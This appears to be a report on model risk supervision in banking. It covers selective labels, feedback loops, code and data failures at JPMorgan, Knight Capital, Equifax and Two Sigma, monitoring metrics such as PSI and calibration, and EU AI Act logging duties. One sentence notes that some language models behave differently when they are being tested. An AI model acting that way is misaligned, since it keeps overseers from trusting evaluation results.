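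The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* draws on a survey of 26 banks, which held around 88% of UK bank assets. More than a third of the banks reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models, according to Finextra's *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*. The Bank of England explained that such models may perform poorly in situations that their training data did not include. The survey figure counts banks rather than models, and it does not measure how large the errors were. The banks also judged their own models, so a bank that was not checking closely would have had little to report.

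The documentation for these models could have been accurate. If a bank had recorded that its data ran from 2012 to 2018, a careful reader might have guessed that a national shutdown lay outside the model's limits, but not how wrong the estimates would be. SHAP would have shown nothing unusual either, because the model was processing its inputs exactly as before. Default figures could also mislead for a while, because payment holidays and government wage support postponed defaults. A bank that compared estimates with defaults in late 2020 might have concluded that its model was too pessimistic.

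### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the labels a model learns from (here, repaid or defaulted) exist only for cases an earlier decision selected.

Suppose 1,000 people with short credit records applied to the bank. Loan officers accepted 100 of them after checking that they had secure jobs, and four of those 100 defaulted. The developers train the new model on those 100 loans, but the model has no input for job security. It therefore estimates a 4% default rate for anyone with a short credit record, which is below the bank's 5% cut-off for automatic approval. If the other 900 would have defaulted at 12%, the rate for all 1,000 would be 11.2%, nearly three times the estimate.

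Validation would not catch this, because the loans the developers held back for testing come from the same 100 people, so the test would confirm the 4%. A supervisor could read an entirely correct validation report and learn almost nothing about the people the bank is about to lend to.

This mistake shows up eventually, as the new borrowers default, but the reverse mistake can last indefinitely. If the model overestimates a group's risk and the bank therefore rejects everyone in it, the bank never collects the evidence that would correct the error. This may not worry a prudential supervisor much, since the bank loses only some profitable business. But a conduct supervisor could be missing that creditworthy people are turned away year after year, because every performance report looks good.

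Better documents can at least list which applicants are missing from the data. A bank can estimate how those applicants would have behaved from how they repaid other lenders, but people who found credit elsewhere may not be typical of those who did not. The most direct method is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. Lending £1,000 each to 500 such people, with a 12% default rate and a 60% loss on each default, would cost about £36,000 before counting the interest they pay, a small sum for a large bank. But some of the 500 would get into debt they could not repay, and affordability rules may prevent the bank from lending to them at all.

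Fraud detection has a milder version of the problem. When a bank blocks a payment, the customer often calls to say it was genuine. The bank learns about many of its false alarms this way, but it learns less about customers who pay another way instead of calling.

### Feedback from the model's own decisions

A model can also change the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Suppose a credit card customer owes £2,000 against a limit of £5,000, a utilisation of 40%. The bank's model rates the customer as slightly risky, and the bank cuts the limit to £2,500. Utilisation is now 80%, although the customer has not borrowed any more. At the next review the model rates the customer as riskier, and other lenders who see the credit file may do the same.

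Pricing works in a similar way. A higher estimate of risk leads to a higher interest rate, which raises the monthly payment and makes default more likely. If the customer defaults, the outcomes analysis counts the default as a success for the model. If the bank then retrains the model on these results, it builds the effect of its own decisions into the next version.

Explanation methods can make this harder to see. SHAP would correctly identify high utilisation as the main reason for the customer's new estimate, and a reader is likely to take that as a fact about the customer's borrowing. To measure the feedback, the bank needs comparable customers whose limits or prices it did not change. It is best to choose this comparison group at random, but some banks will already have a comparison group by accident, for example because they introduced a new policy in one region before another.

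### Three failures in code and data

A firm can describe its method correctly and still run something else because of a mistake in the software or the data. Three well-documented failures show how this happens. The first two, at JPMorgan and Knight Capital, did not involve AI. People could read every formula in JPMorgan's spreadsheets and every rule in Knight Capital's order router, but that did not prevent the errors. Making AI models interpretable is not enough to prevent such errors either, because these models depend on the same kinds of spreadsheets, servers and settings.

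#### JPMorgan's risk model, 2012

Value-at-risk (VaR) estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 95% level is $100 million, it should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. Banks set VaR limits to keep traders from taking too much risk.

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its VaR limit because of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. At the end of the month the bank moved the office to a new VaR model. Its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put the office back within its limit. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year, and a US Senate subcommittee investigated them.

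The bank's reviewers had approved the new model although they knew that staff ran it by hand in spreadsheets, which the reviewers considered error-prone. The office was supposed to automate this. JPMorgan later found, among other mistakes, that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to use their average. If a rate rises from 2.00 to 2.10, the intended formula gives a change of 4.9%, but the mistaken one gives 2.4%. The error probably made markets look about half as volatile as they were, although the bank could not determine exactly how much it had reduced VaR.

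The method would have seemed reasonable to a supervisor who read a description of it. The approval record was more revealing, because it mentioned the manual process. The output was the clearest warning, because the reported risk fell by half overnight although nobody had sold anything. On 10 May the bank returned to its old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

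#### Knight Capital's order router, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 a software error cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the error back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in its order router, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split large orders into small ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new router code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

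When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the setting switched on the old code, Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this activated Power Peg on those as well.

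Knight had some warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

US rules required Knight to keep a written description of its risk controls, partly to help examiners. The description was incomplete and in places wrong, and until July 2012 it omitted a trading desk that had already had several trading errors. A more complete description might still have misled a reader, because Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. By the time Knight stopped them, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Knight's staff also disagreed about whether some of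 their review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

Written procedures could have helped Knight more than written descriptions. The SEC (2013) concluded that a simple rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight settled for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule.

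Today's US guidance on model risk would cover only part of these two failures, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software. JPMorgan's VaR method would count as a model, but a bank could argue that some of the method's spreadsheet steps would not, and a router like Knight's probably would not either. A firm that validates only what counts as a model could miss the kind of fault that caused either loss.

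#### Equifax's credit scores, 2022

In October 2011 Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Equifax, one of the largest US credit bureaus, made a similar mistake with test code. According to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), Equifax introduced the code into a live scoring server on 17 March 2022. The server then began calculating the inputs to credit scores that depend on the date from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax did not correct this until 8 April.

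If the fixed date were a year in the past, an account opened three years ago would count as two years old, making the customer's credit record look shorter than it was. According to Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and about 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. The CFPB found that thousands may have been offered worse terms as a result.

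The scoring formulas, including FICO's, had not changed, so any documents describing them would have been as accurate in late March as in February. A lender that used SHAP to explain a low score might have correctly identified a short credit record in the model's inputs as the main reason, then put this in a refusal notice to someone whose record was actually long. Someone could have found the error by recalculating the inputs for a few real people, or by noticing that many scores had moved on the same day.

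Correcting the code also does not necessarily correct the data. In March 2022, a separate error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but was still removing the duplicates in November. It agreed to a $15 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* shows that the penalty also covered failures in handling customers' disputes, so the amount does not measure the cost of the scoring error.

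### New uses, overrides and overlays

A model can work as its developers intended while the firm uses it for something else. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. It suggests that firms analyse the new use and its limitations, and review the existing controls.

Suppose, as before, that the card division uses the loan model to set credit limits. Two card customers might both have a 3% chance of default. If one would owe £1,000 at default and the other £8,000, the bank's expected losses are £18 and £144. The model does not distinguish between them because it was built for fixed loans, where it did not need to predict how much a customer would owe at default. The bank's inventory would show this use only if the card division reported it, so a supervisor should also ask which systems receive the model's output.

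Overrides change decisions without changing the model. If the loan model's reviewers approve nearly every borderline applicant, the bank's real cut-off is close to 8% rather than 5%. Each reviewer may be following the procedure, so only the approval rate shows that the procedure makes little difference.

Overrides also make it harder to judge the model. Suppose staff approve some applicants whose estimated risk is above 8% because they know of a new job or an inheritance, and those applicants repay. An analyst who did not know this would conclude that the model had overestimated their risk.

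Overlays cause a different problem, because firms often add them when a model has stopped working well. Suppose that in a downturn the bank multiplies every estimate by 1.5. An applicant whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% now goes to a reviewer, and the bank refuses one whose estimate rises from 6% to 9%. The average may be right, but the multiplier is the same for a nurse with a secure job as for someone whose employer is about to close. The model can also get worse without anyone noticing, because the bank keeps adjusting the overlay to make the total look right.

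An explanation method that analyses only the model would explain the 6% but miss the overlay that caused the refusal. Good records of overlays and overrides solve much of this problem. They should show who made each adjustment, why, and when it is due to end.

### Changes that nobody recorded

Two Sigma, a US investment firm that trades using quantitative models, is a clear recent example of an undocumented change. According to the SEC, employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* explains that one weakness was that staff could alter the models, and that employees had warned senior management about it.

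Between 2021 and 2023 one employee at Two Sigma made dozens of unauthorised changes that materially affected 14 live trading models and moved them well away from their intended strategies. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million they had no reason to expect. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to a $90 million penalty in January 2025, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

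Prosecutors later charged the modeller with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports a further allegation that, when the firm uncovered the changes, he made more to hide what he had done. These are only accusations, but if they are true, this is a harder case than Knight or Equifax because someone was actively trying to stop the records from matching the models.

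The descriptions of the models' strategies still matched what the firm had approved, so better descriptions would not have exposed the changes. Running an explanation method every month might have raised suspicion, if someone had noticed that the important inputs had shifted. A more reliable check is to compare the live code and parameters with the approved version automatically, using a system that the modellers cannot edit. The gains also matter, because a supervisor who looked only for losses would have missed most of the money involved.

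Most undocumented changes are probably innocent. For example, a programmer may fix an urgent fault and never update the documentation. A vendor can also update a model without telling the bank. Some language models behave differently when they are being tested, so a firm may record its test results honestly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

### Why the public evidence is thin

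There are few public cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a supervisor or court found that a financial firm's AI behaved differently from what the firm had stated. The closest are the Earnest settlement and the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, and neither record describes the model's behaviour in detail.

Regulators have also acted against false claims about AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto, a restaurant technology company, over misleading statements about an AI product that took drive-through orders but relied heavily on human workers. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025). Presto was not a financial firm, and the SEC was protecting the company's investors, not testing the product. But a bank could make similar misstatements by advertising AI that is mostly human labour or by promising human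 review that rarely happens.

The main reason for the shortage is confidentiality. In the United States, the agencies treat examination reports as their own property, and a bank generally may not publish one without permission. UK and EU law also restrict what supervisors can disclose about individual firms. There are good reasons for this. News of a weakness could frighten depositors before the bank could fix it, and managers speak more openly to examiners if they do not expect their answers to be published.

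As a result, the public mostly learns about failures that caused a large loss, harmed many customers or ended in a penalty. If an examiner finds a faulty input and has the bank correct it within a week, there is no public record of it. The public record therefore has much the same defect as the bank's loan data, because an earlier decision determined which cases anyone can study. It is evidence that each of these failures can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen or which cause is most common. Supervisors could estimate both from their own files and publish totals by cause without naming any firm.

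## What should be monitored once a model is in use?

With so few public cases to learn from, supervisors depend largely on what a firm measures after launch to know how its model is behaving. US guidance leaves most of this to the bank. According to the Federal Reserve, the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the type of model, its materiality, and whether new data or methods have become available. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a more specific aim from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which wants monitoring to show whether changes in a model's operating environment have affected its performance, stability, key assumptions or reliability.

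The table lists eight things the bank in the earlier examples could measure for its loan model.

| Measure | What the bank compares | When the figures arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Input stability | Today's applicants with those in the development data | Within weeks |
| Ranking power | Estimates for borrowers who defaulted with estimates for those who repaid | After a year |
| Calibration | Predicted defaults with actual defaults | After a year |
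| Error costs | Losses from wrong approvals with losses from wrong refusals | After a year, and only in part |
| Disparities | Approval rates and prices in different groups | Within weeks |
| Override rate | Staff decisions with the model's recommendations | Daily |
| Stability of explanations | The main reasons for the same cases at different dates | Monthly |
| Incidents and complaints | Reported problems with the number of decisions | Unpredictably |

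The quick figures mostly show that something has changed, not whether the estimates were right.

### Input stability

Banks usually measure input stability with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into bands, for example by estimated risk. It then compares each band's expected share e, taken from the development data, with its actual share a today:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

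The sum runs over all the bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a band's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the index. The index is zero only if no share has changed.

| Estimated risk | Expected share e | Actual share a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
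| High | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.127** |

By convention, a bank need not act on a PSI below 0.10, should look more closely at one between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if the PSI is higher. Here the PSI is 0.127, so the bank should investigate.

The custom has a weak basis. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis, who used them in an example without tying them to the number of applicants or to how large a change would matter. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, point out that the cut-offs are not based on how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The cut-offs also vary. Minitab's software help page, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, treats 0.2 as a severe difference.

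The number of applicants matters because small samples vary by chance. Suppose the shares in the table came from only 20 applicants, of whom three were low-risk, nine in the middle and eight high-risk. Even if the population had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 applicants in the same proportions, the PSI would still be 0.127, but a difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

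Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people from an unchanged population. The PSI reached 0.25 in about 2% of samples with five equal bands and about 24% with ten. They also simulated a population that had shifted enough to give a true PSI of 0.1, and found that the PSI almost never reached 0.25 in samples of 500. They count this as a failure to detect a moderate shift, which seems a little harsh because the PSI was measuring the shift correctly. A bank would have missed something only if a shift of 0.1 matters.

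A shift of this size could easily matter. Suppose borrowers in the example's three bands default at rates of 1%, 3% and 8%. The average default rate would be 3.75% for the expected mix and 4.70% for the actual mix, a quarter higher. But the PSI does not show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. If the low-risk band had grown to 40% and the high-risk band had shrunk to 15%, the average would have fallen to 2.95% and the PSI would still be 0.127.

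A bank can also change the result by redrawing the bands. If it merges the middle and high bands, their combined share rises from 75% to 85%, and the PSI drops to 0.064. That is too low to call for an investigation, even though the applicants are the same. A supervisor should therefore check that the bank set its bands before it saw the figures.

A bank also needs to know why a shift occurred, which the index cannot show. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's file for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. They also warn that changes in two inputs can cancel out, so a bank that follows only the average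 estimate may miss them. The bank should calculate the index for each important input and for the final estimate.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a better procedure, in which the bank first decides how far any band's share may move, say 5 percentage points, and then tests whether the change exceeds this tolerance, allowing for the number of applicants. With the default rates above, shifts within that tolerance could change the average default rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, which is 0.05 × (1% + 3% + 8%). A manager can convert that into an amount of money, which is hard to do with a PSI of 0.127. The calculation assumes that the default rate within each band stays the same.

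### Calibration and correlated defaults

Default rates can rise even if every band keeps exactly its expected share of borrowers. Suppose a model predicts that 100 of 5,000 borrowers (2%) will default, and 150 do. The PSI could still be zero, because it does not use outcomes. To find the problem, the bank has to check calibration by comparing the predicted number of defaults with the actual number.

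If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 9.9. The result is then about five standard deviations above the prediction, so the bank could be confident that its estimate was too low.

But a recession hits many borrowers at once. If n borrowers each have a chance p of default, and the defaults of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes:

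√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | 150 defaults compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 5.1 standard deviations above |
| 0.001 | 24 | 2.1 above |
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.7 above |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice between two particular borrowers, but it has a large effect on the total number of defaults because 5,000 borrowers form about 12.5 million pairs. With that correlation, 150 defaults would be fairly ordinary.

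Standard deviations are a rough guide here, because correlated defaults tend to produce many fairly good years and a few very bad ones. Suppose the true default rate is 1.7% in three years out of four and 2.9% in the fourth. The model's 2% is right on average, but the bank should expect 145 defaults in the bad year.

Lending to more people barely helps, because all of the borrowers went through the same year. With a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation of the default rate is 0.48 percentage points for 5,000 loans and 0.44 for 500,000. The bank needs data from more years, which it may not have, or from other lenders over the same period. If defaults on similar loans also rose by half at other lenders, the economy is more likely to be the cause. If they hardly changed, the bank should suspect its model or its choice of customers. A supervisor can make this comparison more easily than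 any one bank because it sees figures from many.

The answer also depends on whether the 2% was a long-run average or a forecast for that particular year. A long-run average could still be right after one bad year, but a forecast for that year was wrong, whatever the reason. The bank has lost the money in either case, so a prudential supervisor should ask whether it has enough capital before the statistical argument is settled.

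### Ranking power and the cost of errors

Ranking power is a model's ability to give higher estimates to the people who later default. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose five borrowers had estimates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 9%, and the ones at 4% and 9% defaulted. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with someone who repaid, and the defaulter had the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

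If the model had halved all five estimates, the AUC would still be 0.83. A bank could therefore report excellent ranking power while expecting only half of its losses. The AUC can also fall without the model getting worse. When a bank tightens its lending cut-off, the remaining borrowers are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Calibration and ranking do not measure what each mistake costs. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. It loses £500 on each fraud it misses and spends £10 of staff time on each genuine payment it blocks.

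| Setting | Frauds missed | Genuine payments blocked | Payments classified correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 200 | 0 | 99.8% | £100,000 |
| Moderate | 40 | 1,000 | 99.0% | £30,000 |
| Strict | 20 | 4,000 | 96.0% | £50,000 |

The most accurate setting is the most expensive, because fraud is so rare that a bank can be right 99.8% of the time by ignoring it. The moderate setting is cheapest for the bank, but the £10 figure leaves out the trouble caused to a customer who could not pay a deposit on a flat that day. A conduct supervisor should ask whether the bank counted harm to customers as well as its own costs.

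### Waiting for outcomes

The loan model's calibration figures for December 2026 describe people whom the bank accepted at least a year earlier. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that banks monitor the stability of a model's inputs partly because they cannot check its accuracy until this period has passed.

The bank can look for earlier signs, such as a missed payment in the first three months. Suppose that in past years, 60% of borrowers who eventually defaulted had missed a payment by then, and so had 2% of those who did not default. If the bank expects 100 of its 5,000 new borrowers to default, it should expect about 158 to miss an early payment (60 plus 98). If 230 do, the bank has a warning nine months before the final figures. But the number might be higher only because the bank moved its collection date to the day before most people are paid. The bank also learns little from early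 missed payments about borrowers who get into trouble later, for example because they lose their job.

A challenger model gives results even sooner, because the bank can run it on the same applicants on the day they apply. If the live model estimates a 3% chance of default for applicants from the price-comparison site and the challenger estimates 6%, analysts know which cases to examine, though they still don't know which model is right. Two models trained on the same loans can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The bank also has to maintain and check the second model, although a simple one may be enough.

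A bank can sometimes learn more by not acting on a model's output. Suppose a fraud model blocks 10,000 payments a month, and the bank lets a random 1% of these through as a holdout sample. If 40 of the 100 payments turn out to be fraudulent, then about 40% of the model's alerts are right, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. At £500 per fraud, the bank loses £20,000. To halve the margin, it would need four times as many payments and would lose about £80,000.

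Some of those payments would come from customers whom a fraudster had deceived, so the harm would go beyond financial loss. The bank would have to compensate these customers fully, limit the size of the payments and exclude any that the law requires it to stop. For lending, a holdout is the random sample of refused applicants described earlier. The case for it is strongest when a bank has no other way to learn about a large group of people it turns away.

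### Differences between groups

The lender in the earlier example approved 70% of applicants from one group and 85% from another, which gives an approval-rate ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or 0.82. Under a common rule of thumb borrowed from US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this lender would narrowly pass. But applicants in the first group were twice as likely to be refused (30% compared with 15%). The gap looks smaller in a report that gives only the approval-rate ratio than in one that gives the refusal rates, so a supervisor should ask for the number of approvals and refusals in each group.

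The ratio does not prove discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 90% of applicants with low credit utilisation and 50% of those with high utilisation, regardless of group. If 50% of one group and 87.5% of the other have low utilisation, their approval rates are 70% and 85%. The whole gap then comes from a difference in utilisation. This does not settle whether the gap is acceptable. The lender should still show that utilisation predicts default equally well in both groups and that no equally accurate model would produce a smaller gap.

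A ratio of 1 would not prove that the lender is fair either. The lender could approve 80% of both groups while demanding better credit records from one of them. It could also charge one group more or discourage people from applying, and neither would affect the ratio. The ratio is also less reliable when there are few applicants. If the lender approved 14 of 20 people in one group and 17 of 20 in the other, the ratio would be the same 0.82, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

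To calculate any of this, the lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnic origin and health. The amendment to the EU's AI Act, published by the Council of the EU (2026), allows firms, as an exception, to use such data to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit who can see the sensitive data and delete them afterwards. A bank that uses a high-risk system built by someone else may use the data in this way but does not have to, so a supervisor cannot assume that the bank has checked for bias.

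### Overrides, explanations and complaints

The amended Act also requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such a system. The Act sets no target for how often they should override the system, and no single rate would suit every model.

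If reviewers change 2% of the loan model's recommendations, the model may be very good or the reviewers may not be reading the files. The bank can check by adding practice cases with plainly wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also track what happens after real overrides. Suppose staff override the model to approve 200 people, each with a predicted 9% chance of default, so that about 18 would be expected to default. If only six do, staff are probably using useful information that the model lacks. If 20 do, their judgement has not improved on the model's predictions.

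Explanations are most useful for monitoring when the bank uses the same cases each time. Every month it could run the live model and its explanation method on the same 500 past applicants, using the same comparison group. If the model's estimates change, someone has altered the model or the software around it. If the estimates stay the same but the main reasons change, the most likely cause is an unstable explanation method or a new setting. If neither changes but the reasons given to new applicants do, the new applicants probably differ from earlier ones. However, explanations can stay stable while the model becomes less accurate, as happened in the pandemic.

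Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but their number is a poor guide to how serious a problem is. Most of the people whose scores Equifax lowered had no obvious way to know. The complaints about Apple Card attracted worldwide attention but led to no finding of discrimination. A bank should compare the number of complaints with the number of decisions, record how many complaints it upheld, and check whether several describe the same fault. It should also record near misses, such as an error that staff caught before it reached a customer.

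### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

Totals and averages cannot show why the bank refused a particular person, so the bank needs to record each decision at the time. The table uses one refusal by the loan model as an example.

| Record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, with its code and parameters | The bank reruns a newer version and gets another answer |
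| Inputs as the model received them | Utilisation 72%, credit record three years, with sources and times | Nobody can tell whom a data error affected |
| Output | 6% chance of default | Nobody can check whether a rerun matches |
| Threshold and overlay | Multiply by 1.5; refuse above 8% | A refusal at 6% looks like a mistake |
| Override | None | An analyst may credit the model with a decision that staff made |
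| Final action | Refused, with the reasons sent | Nobody can compare the notice with the decision |

The overlay raised this estimate to 9%, which someone with only the model and the applicant's data could not have worked out.

The bank can test its records by replaying old decisions. It picks 200 at random, runs the saved model version on the saved inputs, and checks that the outputs match. Besides the model's version number, the bank needs the code that prepared the inputs and the customer data as it stood at the time of the decision. If it had kept only a customer's current credit file, it could not reproduce a score based on the March 2022 file. Keeping these records for years means holding a lot of sensitive personal information, so the bank has to restrict access and decide when to delete it.

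### What the AI Act requires

The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and who verified the results, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so a bank might argue that its credit-scoring logs comply even though they omit the overlay that led to the refusal in the example.

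Firms must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A bank that kept the loan model's logs for only six months would delete them before it knew who had defaulted. It would be hard to argue that six months suited the system's purpose. Banks must also keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, which is 20 times the minimum for logs of how the model actually behaved.

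After launch, the provider must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. This is called post-market monitoring. The European Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the plan, but under the amendment it will publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties for credit scoring begin. The Act does not say which measures to use or what results would be acceptable.

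The Act also makes some concessions to banks. A bank that provides an AI system can build post-market monitoring into its existing arrangements if they give equivalent protection. A bank that deploys one meets its monitoring duty by complying with the financial rules on internal governance. A European bank's financial supervisor will therefore heavily influence what the bank measures. The supervisor will usually also enforce the Act for lending systems and can request their logs.

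Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the Act requires it to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. That could cover discriminatory lending, but probably not a model predicting 100 defaults when 150 occurred, so prudential supervisors need another way to learn about such errors.

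### What a short report to a supervisor should contain

The European Central Bank already collects regular figures on the models that banks use to calculate capital. Under the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024), large euro-area banks must report validation results for all their approved internal models of credit, market and counterparty risk. Its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) has separate parts on estimates such as the probability of default and the share of a loan that the bank loses. A standard form lets the ECB compare banks, but a bank may use quite different models to decide who gets a loan.

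The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the US examiner framework mentioned earlier, uses the name that a recent executive order gave to AI. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank's internal reports may include: important uses, the people accountable for them, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, customer compensation, risk concentrations, and the results of independent checks. Most of the list would suit a credit model, although the OCC had mainly generative AI and agents in mind.

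The OCC's list covers governance well but includes few accuracy figures. The ECB collects accuracy figures, but not for every lending model. A useful report would combine the two and add the measures that matter most to customers. A report of this kind on the loan model could fit on two pages.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Use and accountable person | Personal loans up to £25,000; head of retail lending; 60,000 applications this quarter |
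| Changes | Automatic-approval cut-off raised from 5% to 6%; no new model version |
| Inputs | PSI of 0.127, with counts for each band; half of applicants now come from a comparison site |
| Outcomes | 150 defaults against 100 predicted, on loans made a year earlier |
| Groups | Approval rates of 70% and 85%, with counts, before and after allowing for credit history |
| Human decisions | Reviewers changed 2% of recommendations and caught 11 of 50 planted errors |
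| Incidents and complaints | One data error affecting 340 people, all since compensated; 12 complaints upheld |
| Independent checks | 198 of 200 replayed decisions matched; two under investigation |
| Response | Reviewers now check all comparison-site applicants; new validation due in March |

The entries are more informative when read together. The new source of applicants may explain the shift in inputs. The reviewers did poorly on planted errors, which casts doubt on the bank's plan to send them more cases. The defaults came from loans made a year ago, so the higher cut-off cannot have caused them, but it may well lead to more defaults next year.

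The bank should set its tolerances before the period begins and report every measure each time. Otherwise it could choose the tolerances and measures that make the model look best, just as it could choose flattering explanations. If it changes a definition, it should give the figures under both the old and new definitions for at least a year. It should also include the counts, so that the supervisor can recalculate the main results with its own bands and compare them with other banks' results.

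Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, covers both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. The report should therefore describe the worst incidents individually, even if they affected only a few people. Systems that generate text need their own sampling methods, because their rare failures may not show up in any of these figures.

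Quarterly reports on every system would create too much paperwork for both the bank and its supervisor. A bank could report quarterly on its few highly material systems and once a year on the next tier. For the rest, an up-to-date inventory may be enough, provided the supervisor sometimes picks a few supposedly minor models and asks for full reports on them.

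## What changes with language models and AI agents?

The loan model gives each applicant one number, which the bank can later check against whether the borrower repaid. A language model produces text, which is much harder to score. An opinion article in American Banker points out that the older US guidance on model risk was written for deterministic statistical models, which always return the same output for the same input. It adds that applying this guidance rigidly to language models was slowing banks down.

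Two new systems at the same bank illustrate the difficulties. One is a language model that summarises customers' complaints for staff. The other is an agent, built on the same model, that arranges payment plans for borrowers who have fallen behind.

### The same question can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

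Even at a temperature of zero, a language model's answers to the same request often vary in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can swap two tokens that were almost equally likely. The answer a bank gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

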